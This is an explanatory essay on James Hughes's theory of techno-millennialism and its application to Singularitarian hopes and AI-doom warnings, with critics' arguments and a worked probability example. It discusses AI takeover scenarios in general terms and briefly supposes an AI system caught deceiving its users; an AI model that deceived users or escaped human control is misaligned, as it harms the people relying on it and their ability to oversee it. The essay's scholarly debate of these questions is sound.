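# James Hughes on Techno-Millennialism in Singularitarian and AI-Doom Thought

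## What is millennialism, and how did James Hughes apply it to technology?

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will end or be transformed, and that a perfect one will take its place. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ described in chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, but scholars also use it for Buddhist, Islamic and secular movements. The American sociologist James Hughes applied it to hopes and fears about new technology, including superhuman artificial intelligence. In what he calls techno-millennialism, people expect technology to bring about the changes that believers once expected from God.

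Hughes is a transhumanist, meaning he thinks people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He is also on the political left. In 2004 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) to promote the view that technological progress benefits people so long as the technologies are safe and fairly shared. The institute calls this outlook "technoprogressive", as London Futurists quote in *The Politics of Transhumanism, with James Hughes*. IEET's *MAY DAY! 2026* (2026) shows him still doing this work that spring, discussing basic income and progressive taxes with a colleague.

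Hughes set out his argument in two texts. The theory is in "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), an article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, is mostly history and politics.

Hughes begins the 2008 chapter with research on how people judge risk. In 1987, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that cultural outlooks such as egalitarianism and individualism shape people's views of technological dangers. Later researchers found such effects for fairly ordinary risks like handguns, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Hughes thinks that different, deeper biases affect how people judge dangers to the whole species, and that the history of religion is the best place to study them.

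### Three kinds of millennialism

Christian theologians have long disagreed about how Christ's return relates to the thousand years. Hughes turns their positions into a general classification based on how much each leaves for humans to do.

Premillennialists believe that everything will get worse until rescue comes from outside, and that nobody can alter the timetable. The most a believer can do is save souls before the end. Hughes's examples include the Millerites, nineteenth-century Americans who followed the lay scholar William Miller in reading current events as the fulfilment of a schedule in Revelation. Their ideas helped inspire the Seventh-day Adventists, who have survived the failure of predictions of specific dates. Hughes finds a secular version of the same attitude among some Marxists, who believe that capitalism's own impersonal workings will impoverish the world's people and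 unite them in revolution. In their view, the revolutionary's job is to explain this to the workers and perhaps hurry it along.

Amillennialists believe that the new age has already begun, however bad things still look. Augustine counted the thousand years from Christ's first coming, which makes them the age of the Church, and most Western Christians held some version of this view for almost 1,500 years, according to Christianity Today's *Apocalypse Not* (2008). Hughes's chapter also describes the Oneida Community in upstate New York (1848–1881). Its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, taught that the Second Coming had happened in the year 70, so believers should live as though in heaven and give up monogamy and private property. The secular counterparts are Communists in other countries who believed that Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China was already a paradise, which the rest of humanity would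 eventually join.

Post-millennialists think that people must build the new world themselves. Some Christian post-millennialists campaigned against slavery and alcohol to bring the Kingdom of Heaven closer, and others now want a state under Christian rule. Hughes also cites a Buddhist scripture in which humanity, sickened by a terrible war, creates a civilisation of billions of healthy and very long-lived people for Maitreya, the coming Buddha. His secular example is Marxism-Leninism, whose adherents regard socialism as more or less assured but think the working class may lack direction for centuries unless a revolutionary party leads it.

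Marxists appear in all three categories, so which kind of millennialist a person is depends on what they think is left to do, not on what they forecast. For example, two people can expect superhuman AI in the same year, but one may wait for it while the other organises.

### Messiahs, utopias and apocalypses

Hughes defines messianism as millennialism that gives a central role to the actions of a particular leader or movement. He describes Osama bin Laden as the latest in a long line of Arab leaders who claimed the mantle of the Mahdi, the Islamic redeemer, or whose followers claimed it for them. Messianism also appears in secular politics, as in the legends that George Washington could never tell a lie. Hughes reserves the term millenarianism for movements whose members believe that violence against the old order will help bring about the new one.

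Utopianism and apocalypticism are beliefs about how history will turn out. In the 2008 chapter, a utopian believes that history is bound to turn out wonderfully, and Hughes counts the Enlightenment belief in inevitable progress as an example. An apocalyptic believer expects a cataclysm, or even the end of history. Thinking that something very bad may happen is not enough to make someone apocalyptic, because most millennialists expect very bad things on the way to very good ones.

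By Hughes's account, few religious believers have expected the world to end without redemption. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, where gods and humans are defeated and the earth perishes, a new earth rises and a few survivors live on in peace. The idea of an ending with nothing after it became popular only in modern, secular times, especially since the invention of nuclear weapons. This weakens the case for treating predictions of human extinction as a new form of old religious belief. The parallel is much closer for technological optimists, who promise roughly what prophets have usually promised.

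### Four tendencies and a shared error

Hughes draws from these definitions four "dysfunctional" tendencies for people to watch for in their own thinking. Utopian optimism and apocalyptic pessimism, which he calls the manic and depressive errors, distort people's estimates of what will happen. Fatalist passivity and messianism distort their estimates of what anyone can do about it. The fatalist thinks that human action makes no difference, while the messianist thinks that one person, group or project has a unique role in securing the good outcome. Tendencies from the two pairs can combine, so an optimist may be a fatalist who is sure that nothing can stop progress, and a pessimist may be a messianist who is sure that only one small team can save humanity from ruin.

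Hughes thinks each of the four is sometimes justified; he considers dread entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example. But he believes that, as biases, they all lead people to underrate collective action, by which he means political engagement, popular movements and changes in state policy. Those who find politics too slow or uncertain may then favour authoritarian leaders or violence, which seem quick and decisive. They also tend to divide the world into friends and enemies of the great event, and to treat heretics as more dangerous than outsiders. Hughes would rather regulate whole fields of technology than hunt for particular villains or saviours.

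The charge that millennialists neglect policy is true of the fatalist by definition, and nearly so of the utopian, because an outcome that is coming anyway needs no policy. Hughes argues briefly that messianists want the public to approve of their mission and have no interest in winning support for a policy. He gives no separate argument about the pessimist, and the charge looks weakest there, since a person who expects disaster may well lobby hardest for a law against it. The same chapter also contains a good deal of evidence against the charge. Hughes credits millennial hopes with drawing people into medieval peasant revolts and the American civil rights movement, where they took risks together against long odds. Neglect of policy is better treated as a habit to check for than as a consequence of millennial beliefs.

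Hughes's account of the Year 2000 problem suggests what he would like to see instead. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had stored years as two digits, and in the late 1990s writers warned that power plants and air traffic control would fail in the first seconds of 2000. Some people bought guns and food and waited for society to collapse. Meanwhile, governments and companies trained hundreds of thousands of engineers to repair the old code and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on improvements. The date passed quietly, and Hughes sides with the analysts who credit the repairs, though he grants that the amount spent may not have been right. He contrasts this with the American response to bioterrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when, he argues, apocalyptic fear helped divert money and attention from natural epidemics such as pandemic flu, which he judged more likely and more deadly.

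### From Bacon to the transhumanists

In the 2012 article, Hughes traces the history of techno-millennialism. He writes that people have always wanted a just society and a long, healthy life, and that every millennial prophecy promises both. Before the Enlightenment they looked to religion and magic for these things, and afterwards to science and political reform. Hughes says the thesis that ideas of progress are Christian expectation in secular form is not novel, and he cites earlier scholars, including Carl Becker, who published *The Heavenly City of the Eighteenth-Century Philosophers* in 1932.

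The starting date in his title comes from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a novel about a society under a scientific elite whose researchers try to prolong life, restore youth and make new species. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet was predicting that reason would conquer disease, death and oppression, and Denis Diderot had suggested that sophisticated machines might have minds. Bostrom tells much the same story in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, which also includes Bacon and Condorcet, but he stresses the break with religion. In his account, the period produced a humanism based on science and critical reason rather than the revelation earlier thinkers had relied on. The two histories are compatible, because a hope that began in religion can later acquire better grounds. Its origin alone therefore doesn't settle whether it is reasonable.

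Hughes acknowledges that the most influential movement of this type in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was eugenics. But he reports that transhumanists prefer to trace their movement to scientists such as J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane, a British Marxist, rejected eugenics as authoritarian pseudo-science and proposed in *Daedalus* (1923) that people would one day choose their own genetic traits. J. D. Bernal, another Marxist, imagined in 1929 that humans would colonise space in modified bodies, with their brains linked to machines.

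The biologist Julian Huxley, a friend of Haldane's, gave transhumanism its name. Hughes dates Huxley's coinage to the 1920s, which is a common mistake. Huxley used the word in a 1951 lecture, and the supposed use in 1927 is an error, according to *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016). The mistake doesn't weaken Hughes's larger argument, and Huxley is one of the better examples in support of it. He was trying to promote what he called a "religion for the future", which he eventually named transhumanism, as Dunér relates in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*.

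An organised movement came much later, in the late 1980s, when the philosopher Max More gathered a group in southern California called the Extropians. They combined transhumanism with anarcho-capitalism, the wish to replace the state with free markets. They hoped that nanotechnology would let people live indefinitely and copy their minds into machines, and they blamed government regulation for the slow pace of medicine. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as a more academic and politically mixed alternative. It took the name Humanity+ in 2009.

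Hughes has a stake in the association's later history because he was its executive director from 2004 to 2006. He says the association gave up the millennial message to be taken seriously by scientists and academics, and that a "millennialist spinoff sect", the Singularitarians, took it up.

### The Singularity

Singularitarians expect the Singularity and treat it as the central event of the human future. It is the predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and improves itself, making what follows unpredictable. The term is an analogy with black holes, at whose centres physicists can no longer predict how the laws of nature will work. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He reasoned that once something more intelligent than a human being drives progress,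 progress will go much faster and will include making still more intelligent things, each in less time than the last. Developments that people had expected to be a million years away might arrive within a century. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come about through computers, networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain.

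Hughes names Vinge as the first to propose the Singularity, but Vinge credited earlier writers. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked of technological change approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, though he seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. In the 1960s I. J. Good argued that a machine that beat humans at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2008 Hughes also narrowed Vinge's forecast to 2023, thirty years after Vinge's essay. Vinge had said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

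The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the most prominent Singularitarian in Hughes's account, makes detailed forecasts, whereas Vinge argued that forecasting breaks down. Kurzweil extends curves such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. He finds the same accelerating pattern in genetics, telecommunications and the miniaturisation of machines, and concludes that people will merge with machine intelligence and live far longer. In 2005 he predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045, and he kept that date in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

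Scholars disagree about which of the three kinds of millennialism techno-millennialism belongs to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a dictionary of millenarian movements, the anthropologist Susannah Crockford compares its optimistic form to postmillennialism, because people create the golden age gradually through their own efforts. Hughes thinks most Singularitarians expect the technology to arrive whatever anyone does, which puts them closer to premillennialists with a timetable. Vinge gives some support to each reading. He was certain that no government could prevent the Singularity, but he also wrote that humans would set it off and were free to choose the conditions in which it began.

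## What does Hughes's 2012 paper say about Singularitarians and AI catastrophe?

In about three pages of his 2012 article, Hughes argues that Singularitarians are millennialists. He matches what each of a handful of well-known writers expects with something in religious prophecy. Kurzweil had already joked about the likeness by including a picture of himself in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a street prophet announcing the End Times. But Hughes reports that most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison and insist that they are extrapolating from evidence.

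### The parallels with prophecy

Kurzweil expects human and machine minds to merge. He also expects that by the middle of the century, people will be able to copy their consciousness into machines and technology will have solved hunger and climate change. Hughes discusses these familiar promises only briefly.

In the same issue of *Zygon*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil more fully with three popular evangelical writers in *The Singularity and the Rapture*. The closest match is Hal Lindsey, who treated the Bible as a timetable for the near future in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Lindsey took Jesus's remark that "this generation" would live to see the end to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, so he thought everything might happen within about forty years. First Christ would take believers up into the sky, which evangelicals call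 the Rapture. Seven years of Tribulation would follow, with all-out war, then a thousand years of peace under Christ, and finally a new heaven and earth that Christ would make from the atoms of the old. Kurzweil also describes a future in stages. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and puts the Singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outwards through matter until the whole universe is intelligent.

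Cole-Turner notes that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know beforehand. In Lindsey's account people can do little except accept Jesus, whereas in Kurzweil's they build the machines that start the changes, although superhuman intelligence then takes over. Cole-Turner says people tend to revise schedules like these when they fail. The first Christians, for example, expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and when that didn't happen they changed the details and kept the faith. He leaves open whether Singularitarians will have to do the same. He also doesn't decide whether the two visions are so alike because religion taught people to expect a transformed future or because technologists are inventing a religion of their own.

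Hughes takes his example of the damned from the computer scientist Hans Moravec. In *Robot* (2000), Moravec predicts that humanity's "artificial progeny" will spread into space and may eventually do things that the old Earth cannot survive. He expects that anything that fails to keep up with its neighbours will probably be eaten, and its matter, energy and useful thoughts used for somebody else's goals. He thinks this may be the routine fate of humans "who dally too long on slow Earth". Hughes reads the passage as damnation for late adopters and the millennium for the elect. It does divide people into those who transform themselves in time and those who perish. But judgement is a large part of what damnation means, and Moravec's latecomers perish because they lose a competition, not because anyone judges them.

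Hughes writes that most Singularitarians have a "Left Behind" expectation, an allusion to a bestselling series of novels about the people who miss the Rapture. In his account, they suppose that they and other well-connected technical people will be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. Some are sure that enhanced humans and friendly machines will treat everyone else with godlike compassion, while others are less hopeful. Hughes calls this merger the "Rapture of the Nerds", the title of a 2012 novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross. The novel is also the only source he cites for what most Singularitarians expect. It shows that the joke was in circulation, but it is not enough to show that most Singularitarians held the belief.

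Hughes discusses AI catastrophe mainly through Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who thinks a "Terminator" outcome, in which AI makes war on humanity, is more likely than the happy one Kurzweil predicts. Hughes says that few Singularitarians are as anxious as de Garis or as optimistic as Kurzweil. In his conclusion, however, he writes that more of them are becoming convinced that a Terminator outcome is likely. He gives no figures for either claim, so the article is weak evidence of how common belief in AI doom was in 2012.

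Hughes says more about why Singularitarians doubted that people could stay in control. Vinge had recommended improving human intelligence to keep ahead of the machines. Most Singularitarians thought this would fail because computers are far easier to change than organic brains. Hughes reports this argument without answering it. The argument has no obvious counterpart in prophecy, and a person could accept it without expecting a perfect world to follow.

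Some futurists welcome the comparison with religion. John Smart, who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, expects telecommunications to link people to one another and to machines until a collective intelligence emerges, which he calls the Global Brain. He compares this to the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that human minds would join in a "noosphere" and eventually reach union with God at an "Omega Point". The Mormon Transhumanist Association goes further and treats transhumanism as the fulfilment of Mormon prophecy. In a 2006 document, its members compared the Millennium with the Singularity point by point, saying that both are near, both will change bodies and minds, and human work may help bring about both. These parallels are the best documented in the article because the believers drew them themselves. They also have the least to do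 with AI doom, since Smart's scenario is hopeful and the Mormon document mentions risks only as something to review and reduce.

Hughes's last parallel is between prophecy and technological progress, both seen as unfolding whatever people do. Kurzweil insists that his trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that humanity and technology have been evolving together towards spreading intelligence through the universe. In his 2008 chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Hughes cited several writers who object that Kurzweil leaves out technologies that stalled because the design problems were too hard or people were slow to adopt them. He also cited Kelly's observation that most predictions of escape into machines fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, which Kelly took as a sign of optimistic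 bias.

### What the membership survey measured

Nearly all of this evidence comes from prominent people's books, and their readers may believe something else. The article does include some figures on ordinary transhumanists, from Hughes's 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association's roughly 5,000 members. He doesn't say how many replied. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than from divine intervention, grace or redemption. Ninety percent denied that there were clear, divinely set limits on what humans should do. Two-thirds were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, while a third reported some kind of religion or spirituality, including 8% who were Christian and 4% who were Buddhist.

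The answers show that few members were waiting for God, but they don't test Hughes's claim. The survey asked members to choose between human effort and divine help, and a techno-millennialist would answer just as any secular engineer would. For Singularitarians, Hughes needed a question that asked them to choose between human effort and technology that advances by itself.

Another problem with the survey is that most of the answers probably came from people outside the group Hughes was describing, since he says that only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050. A better survey would have asked Singularitarians whether a government could delay superintelligence and who they thought would benefit from it.

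### Yudkowsky and the messianic charge

Hughes directs his sharpest criticism at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which he describes as the largest Singularitarian organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught philosopher, headed SIAI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute aimed to build a "friendly AI", a superintelligence designed to be benevolent towards people. Hughes sets out the reasoning behind such a project roughly as follows. Superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, and governments are too slow and stupid to avert a catastrophe. The future therefore depends on a few computer scientists, because only the small groups trying to build the first superintelligence can affect the outcome, by putting "friendliness code" at its core.

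Hughes calls this the messianic version of Singularitarianism. He argues that the institute's staff were making a "semi-monastic" effort to build "a literal deus ex machina", which he considers a form of magical thinking. The Latin phrase means "god from the machine" and comes from ancient plays in which a crane lowered gods onto the stage to rescue the characters.

"Messianic" fits this reasoning fairly well by Hughes's own definition. The charge of magical thinking needs a separate argument, because magical thinking is a mistake about what causes what. To show that Yudkowsky made such a mistake, Hughes would have to explain why programmers could not design a friendly AI, or why the first superintelligence would matter less than Yudkowsky supposed. He does neither, and his references include nothing by Yudkowsky.

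Instead he refers readers to his 2008 chapter, which he says analysed Yudkowsky and SIAI as messianic. But the body of the chapter, in the version Bostrom and Cirkovic published, mentions neither. Its messianic figures are religious and political leaders, such as bin Laden and Mao. Its pages on technology discuss people like Kurzweil, Moravec, Smart and Bill Joy, a software executive who wanted the world to give up research on self-replicating technologies. The closest it gets to discussing SIAI is its general warning about groups and projects that claim a unique role in history.

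Hughes may have been thinking of a different version. That April, Lincoln Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, quoted an abstract that does not appear in the book, but neither the abstract nor Cannon's summary names Yudkowsky or SIAI. In July Hughes gave a talk based on the chapter at a conference in Oxford. His entry in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) lists messianism as one of four biases but names no one. He may have said more in the talk itself, which survives in a recording, the University of Oxford's *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008). Unless the analysis turns up there or in a draft, the one-sentence charge against SIAI is best dated to 2012.

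In 2008, Yudkowsky spoke at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference a few hours before Hughes, and his chapter on errors of reasoning about global risks follows Hughes's in the book. Neither his conference abstract nor his chapter reads much like prophecy. The abstract argued that humanity's success against such risks might depend simply on staying in a scientific and engineering frame of mind. The chapter (Yudkowsky, 2008) points out that hardly anyone would choose to destroy the world, since even the greedy and the reckless need somewhere to pursue their goals, and concludes that if it happens it will probably be by mistake. This account has no Antichrist figure. A messianist can still be calm and technical, however, so neither text rules out that he believed his own project had a unique role.

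Hughes had used the phrase "deus ex machina" about ten years earlier, in *The Politics of Transhumanism*. He said there that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no particular collective action, and that it would raise up a technical elite and most likely wipe out everybody else. A member of the Singularity Institute objected in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" The writer also said that the institute's own publications contradicted the claim about the elite. The first objection is a good answer to a charge of passivity, but it doesn't answer the later charge of messianism, because Hughes uses that term for a small team working hard to save the world.

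Hughes never argues that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. In the 2012 article he writes favourably of Bostrom's work on human extinction, which began with a 2001 paper and led to a research programme at Oxford. He thinks the growing attention to such dangers forced many transhumanists to think seriously about regulation and security. He disagrees with SIAI about the remedy, because he thinks its members expected a piece of engineering to provide protection that should come from public policy.

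### Hughes's side in the dispute

Hughes's article is partly an account of his fight with Singularitarians inside the transhumanist movement. He names the billionaire investor Peter Thiel as SIAI's principal backer. Thiel also funded anti-ageing research, work on floating city-states and a campaign group that supported the libertarian Republican Ron Paul. Hughes thinks libertarians like the idea of the Singularity partly because, if the technology is coming anyway, nobody needs a government to bring it about.

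Hughes writes that libertarians and Singularitarians set out in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association. They pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a leader of the floating-city movement and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. He says they then came to dominate organised transhumanism with Thiel's funding, even though his own surveys had found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one.

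This account comes from the losing side and doesn't fit easily with what Hughes wrote at the time. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult*, a critic's blog post from February 2009, quotes him as saying that work on catastrophic risks had contributed to the "declining influence of the anti-statist right" among transhumanists. The 2012 article repeats much of this passage but omits the decline. Both statements could be true, since libertarians may have been losing the argument among members while they organised to win the board, but Hughes had plainly changed his mind about who was winning.

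Hughes's experience gave him close knowledge of the people he was writing about, and also a reason to describe them unkindly. He goes straight from SIAI's project to Thiel's politics, and soon blames hedge fund managers like Thiel for part of the global financial crisis. A reader could easily conclude that friendly AI was a libertarian cause. Even if most of its supporters were libertarians, that would not be evidence about whether a superintelligence could be dangerous or whether anyone could make it safe.

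Hughes described his alternative in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) as "democratic transhumanism", though he and others later settled on "technoprogressive". Its supporters want governments to fund research, regulate new technologies for safety, and include human enhancement in universal health care so that enhancement doesn't become a privilege of the rich. In the 2007 survey, 16% of respondents described themselves as technoprogressives. Hughes believed that the financial crisis had revived their cause by making the Singularitarians look like escapists.

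Hughes doesn't ask technoprogressives to give up millennial hopes. He ends the article by imagining that the crisis might produce a new movement combining "egalitarian millennialism" with faith in technology. It would promise anti-ageing treatment and cognitive enhancement for all, along with a basic income, shorter working weeks and a world government. This is at least as sweeping as most of what he criticises, so he cannot think that a hope is discredited just by being millennial. He objects to leaving the future to a small elite, and to hopes that only a few people would share in. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had once called transhumanism the most dangerous ideology in the world, but by 2012 he was calling for a global egalitarian movement that also embraced new technology. Hughes closes by suggesting that a millennialist transhumanism might be the answer.

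## Does a resemblance to religious prophecy count against warnings about AI?

Hughes's answer in 2008 was that it depends on the evidence. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book is about the biases that come with millennial feeling, and he says he isn't trying to settle whether technology is accelerating or whether catastrophic risks are real. He also distinguishes the fear of nuclear war, which could plainly happen, from the fear of an end that only a prophecy foretells. In the abstract of the chapter, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he hopes that knowing the typical biases will help people separate well-grounded estimates of risk from "psycho-cultural baggage".

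Hughes thinks even extreme attitudes can be correct, such as dread during the Cuban missile crisis or fatalism about a gamma-ray burst from colliding neutron stars, which nobody could do anything about. Millennial anxiety can also be useful. It helped get the Year 2000 repairs funded, and Hughes sees similar effects in energy conservation and the testing of industrial chemicals. He even suggests that people had too little apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues to make governments prepare for them, which seems prescient given that he wrote it twelve years before Covid-19. On this view, people who notice a millennial pattern in their own thinking should look again for alternatives they have ignored, but they may find that their fear was justified.

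The 2012 article has no such disclaimer, so a reader who starts there could easily take the parallels with prophecy as an argument that Singularitarians are wrong. Hughes doesn't make that argument, but others do.

### The case for disbelief

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a widely read version of this argument at a web conference in Zagreb in October 2016. His talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), attacks Bostrom's book of the same name, which argues that a self-improving machine could quickly outstrip humanity and pursue goals that leave no room for people. People still discover the talk through pieces like Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

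Cegłowski looks at the idea in two ways. The first, which he calls the inside view, is to examine the arguments. His many objections to them don't involve religion. He argues that great intelligence doesn't guarantee control over less intelligent creatures, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also thinks a complex mind would probably have complex motives, and wouldn't devote itself to making paper clips. And he says the AI that worked in 2016 depended on huge amounts of data and had no obvious part that a machine could keep tweaking to make itself smarter.

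On the outside view, you ignore the arguments and look at who is making them. Cegłowski imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You may not be able to fault their case, but you can tell from the robes, the beads and the remote compound that they are a cult. He sees similar signs among believers in superintelligence. They expect an all-powerful being that will be either benevolent or devilish, they have four routes to immortality, and they want action and money now. He thinks such ideas are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts.

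Cegłowski defends letting appearances outweigh an argument you can't fault. He takes his defence from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man kept being convinced by cranks' alternative histories even though they contradicted one another. If bad arguments regularly convince you, your being convinced is weak evidence that an argument is right. This rule is sensible for people who have no way of checking a claim but poor for those who can check, as Cegłowski's own opening story illustrates. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The fear was apocalyptic, and physicists at Los Alamos dealt with it by calculating whether the reaction would keep itself going. Cegłowski replies that they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody could test AI risk by experiment with the technology of 2016. But that is a reason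 to be unsure about the danger, not to be confident that it is imaginary.

An undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies presented a more careful version of this argument to an audience of effective altruists. The student argued that predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record, so anyone making a new one has to show why it is different. Climate scientists can do this because, of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 got the rate about right. AI researchers, however, have a history of promising too much. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, ran from 1981 to 1992 and cost $850 million but achieved little. Given these records, the student thought the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century was too high, compared with his 0.1% for climate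 change.

This is mainly an argument about accuracy, and it would work as well against a field with no religious overtones, so the religious parallel adds less than the student thinks. A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years pointed out that environmentalism has a strong apocalyptic streak too. The student answered that climate science has no virtual heaven and no single being that remakes the world. That is true, but the virtual heaven belongs to the hopes of people like Kurzweil, and Ord's warning would be the same without it.

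Ruby Thelot (2026) goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot divides the typical end-times story into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of trials, a threat to survival, a rescue and a utopia. In Thelot's account, fears about AI fit all six, and the rescuers are the researchers who make the machine share human values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an "expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

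Real dangers also fit the pattern. Thelot illustrates two of the stages with an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. A government would be foolish to ignore such a warning from astronomers just because it resembled a prophecy. Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The many failures are evidence against methods such as calculating dates from scripture, but a list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

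None of these three critics cites Hughes. The student and Thelot both draw on the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who in 2008 compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. No one working on AI safety seems to have published a direct reply to Hughes's 2012 article either, and the existing replies are to the general argument.

### Where a belief comes from

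People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a belief only because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and he was right about the structure despite the idea's strange origin.

A debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unreliable because what causes people to hold it does not depend on whether it is true, is more respectable. If a smoke alarm goes off at random, the noise is not evidence for or against a fire, but you could still look in the kitchen to find out whether there is one.

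Applied to AI doom, the argument would be roughly that people who grow up surrounded by apocalyptic stories tend to find such stories plausible. They would find AI doom plausible even if AI were harmless, so the fact that many of them believe in it is weak evidence about AI.

The first step has some support. In 2012 Hughes cited a survey in which 22% of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetimes, compared with 14% of respondents across 21 countries. The second step is much harder to establish. A critic would need to show, for instance, that people with an apocalyptic upbringing are more likely to believe in AI doom than other people who know the same facts. Cegłowski, the student and Thelot show only that the stories are alike, and leave the reader to assume that the old story caused belief in the new one.

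Even a successful debunking argument would only weaken trust in believers' testimony. That would matter, because testimony makes up a good part of the public case for the warnings. Ord, for example, relies partly on surveys of AI researchers about when they expect machines to outperform human workers. But if an experimenter catches an AI system deceiving its users, their religious background is irrelevant as long as other people can repeat the test.

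Long chains of reasoning like Bostrom's fall in between. Anyone can check them, but a reader drawn to the conclusion may accept a weak step. The best protection is to examine each step separately, preferably with help from people who dislike the conclusion. Cegłowski does this when he lists six premises behind the fear of superintelligence, and that part of his talk is more useful than the part about religion.

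Believers can also make the same argument about people who dismiss the warnings. Some people own shares in AI companies, and many would rather not think about extinction, so they have reasons to dismiss the warnings whether or not they are true.

### How much the resemblance should count

The resemblance counts for something. It is some evidence against a warning if false warnings look like prophecies more often than true ones do. An invented example shows roughly how strong that evidence is.

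Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 claims about a coming catastrophe are true, and that 80% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones resemble millennial prophecy. That makes 80 true claims and 810 false ones with the resemblance, so the resemblance lowers a claim's chance of being true only slightly, from 10% to about 9% (80 in 890).

If only 20% of the true claims take that form, there are 20 of them alongside the same 810 false ones, and the chance drops to 20 in 830, or about 2.4%. That is much lower, but it would still be an alarming chance of human extinction. Cegłowski complains that AI alarmists multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, but a 2.4% chance of extinction is worth taking seriously without multiplying it by an enormous number.

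How much the resemblance counts against a warning therefore depends on how often true warnings look millennial, which depends on which features you count. Urgency and huge stakes are poor signs of falsehood, since any true warning of a nearby catastrophe would have both. That only a few people understand the danger is not a much better sign, because this is normal when a danger is new. A promise of eternal life is more suspicious, and so is a predicted date within the forecaster's lifetime. Someone can warn about AI without either of these, and the people who promise eternal life are mostly optimists.

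In an online discussion of Cegłowski's talk among people sympathetic to AI safety, one commenter accepted that it gave a real reason for doubt but pointed out that the reason should count only once. Someone who lowered their estimate from 10% to 2.4% after hearing Cegłowski shouldn't lower it again after reading Thelot, who points to much the same likeness. A second, similar reduction would bring the estimate to about 0.5%, even though they had learned almost nothing new.

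The same writer thought that AI risk stands out from other apocalyptic beliefs because so many visibly impressive people take it seriously. This reply is weaker, because Cegłowski already suspects that very clever people are unusually prone to this belief, and people who have read the same few books don't provide independent evidence. Another participant complained that you can't argue with someone who refuses on principle to consider arguments. That seems too pessimistic. The outside view is a good way to decide which strange claims are worth reading about, and someone can start with it and still read the arguments.

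### The differences that Singularitarians list

Hughes's 2012 article quotes a reply from Wikipedia that he presumes a Singularitarian wrote. According to the passage, the Singularity and the Rapture have some similarities but also crucial differences. For example, the Singularity would have natural causes, its outcome is uncertain, it depends on what people do, and insiders get no special privilege. Hughes doesn't examine these differences one by one, but some fit the beliefs he describes elsewhere in the article much better than others.

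The claim about natural causes is mostly right. Kurzweil, Moravec, Vinge and de Garis all expect machines to bring about the change, and only religious transhumanists such as the Mormon group involve God. This difference also mattered most to Hughes in 2008, when he contrasted nuclear war with supernatural prophecy. Giving a natural cause makes a claim testable, but not necessarily likely. Marxists also gave natural causes for a revolution that was supposed to be inevitable.

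The group as a whole is uncertain about the outcome, with views ranging from de Garis's pessimism to Kurzweil's optimism. But many of them are much surer that the Singularity will happen than about what will follow.

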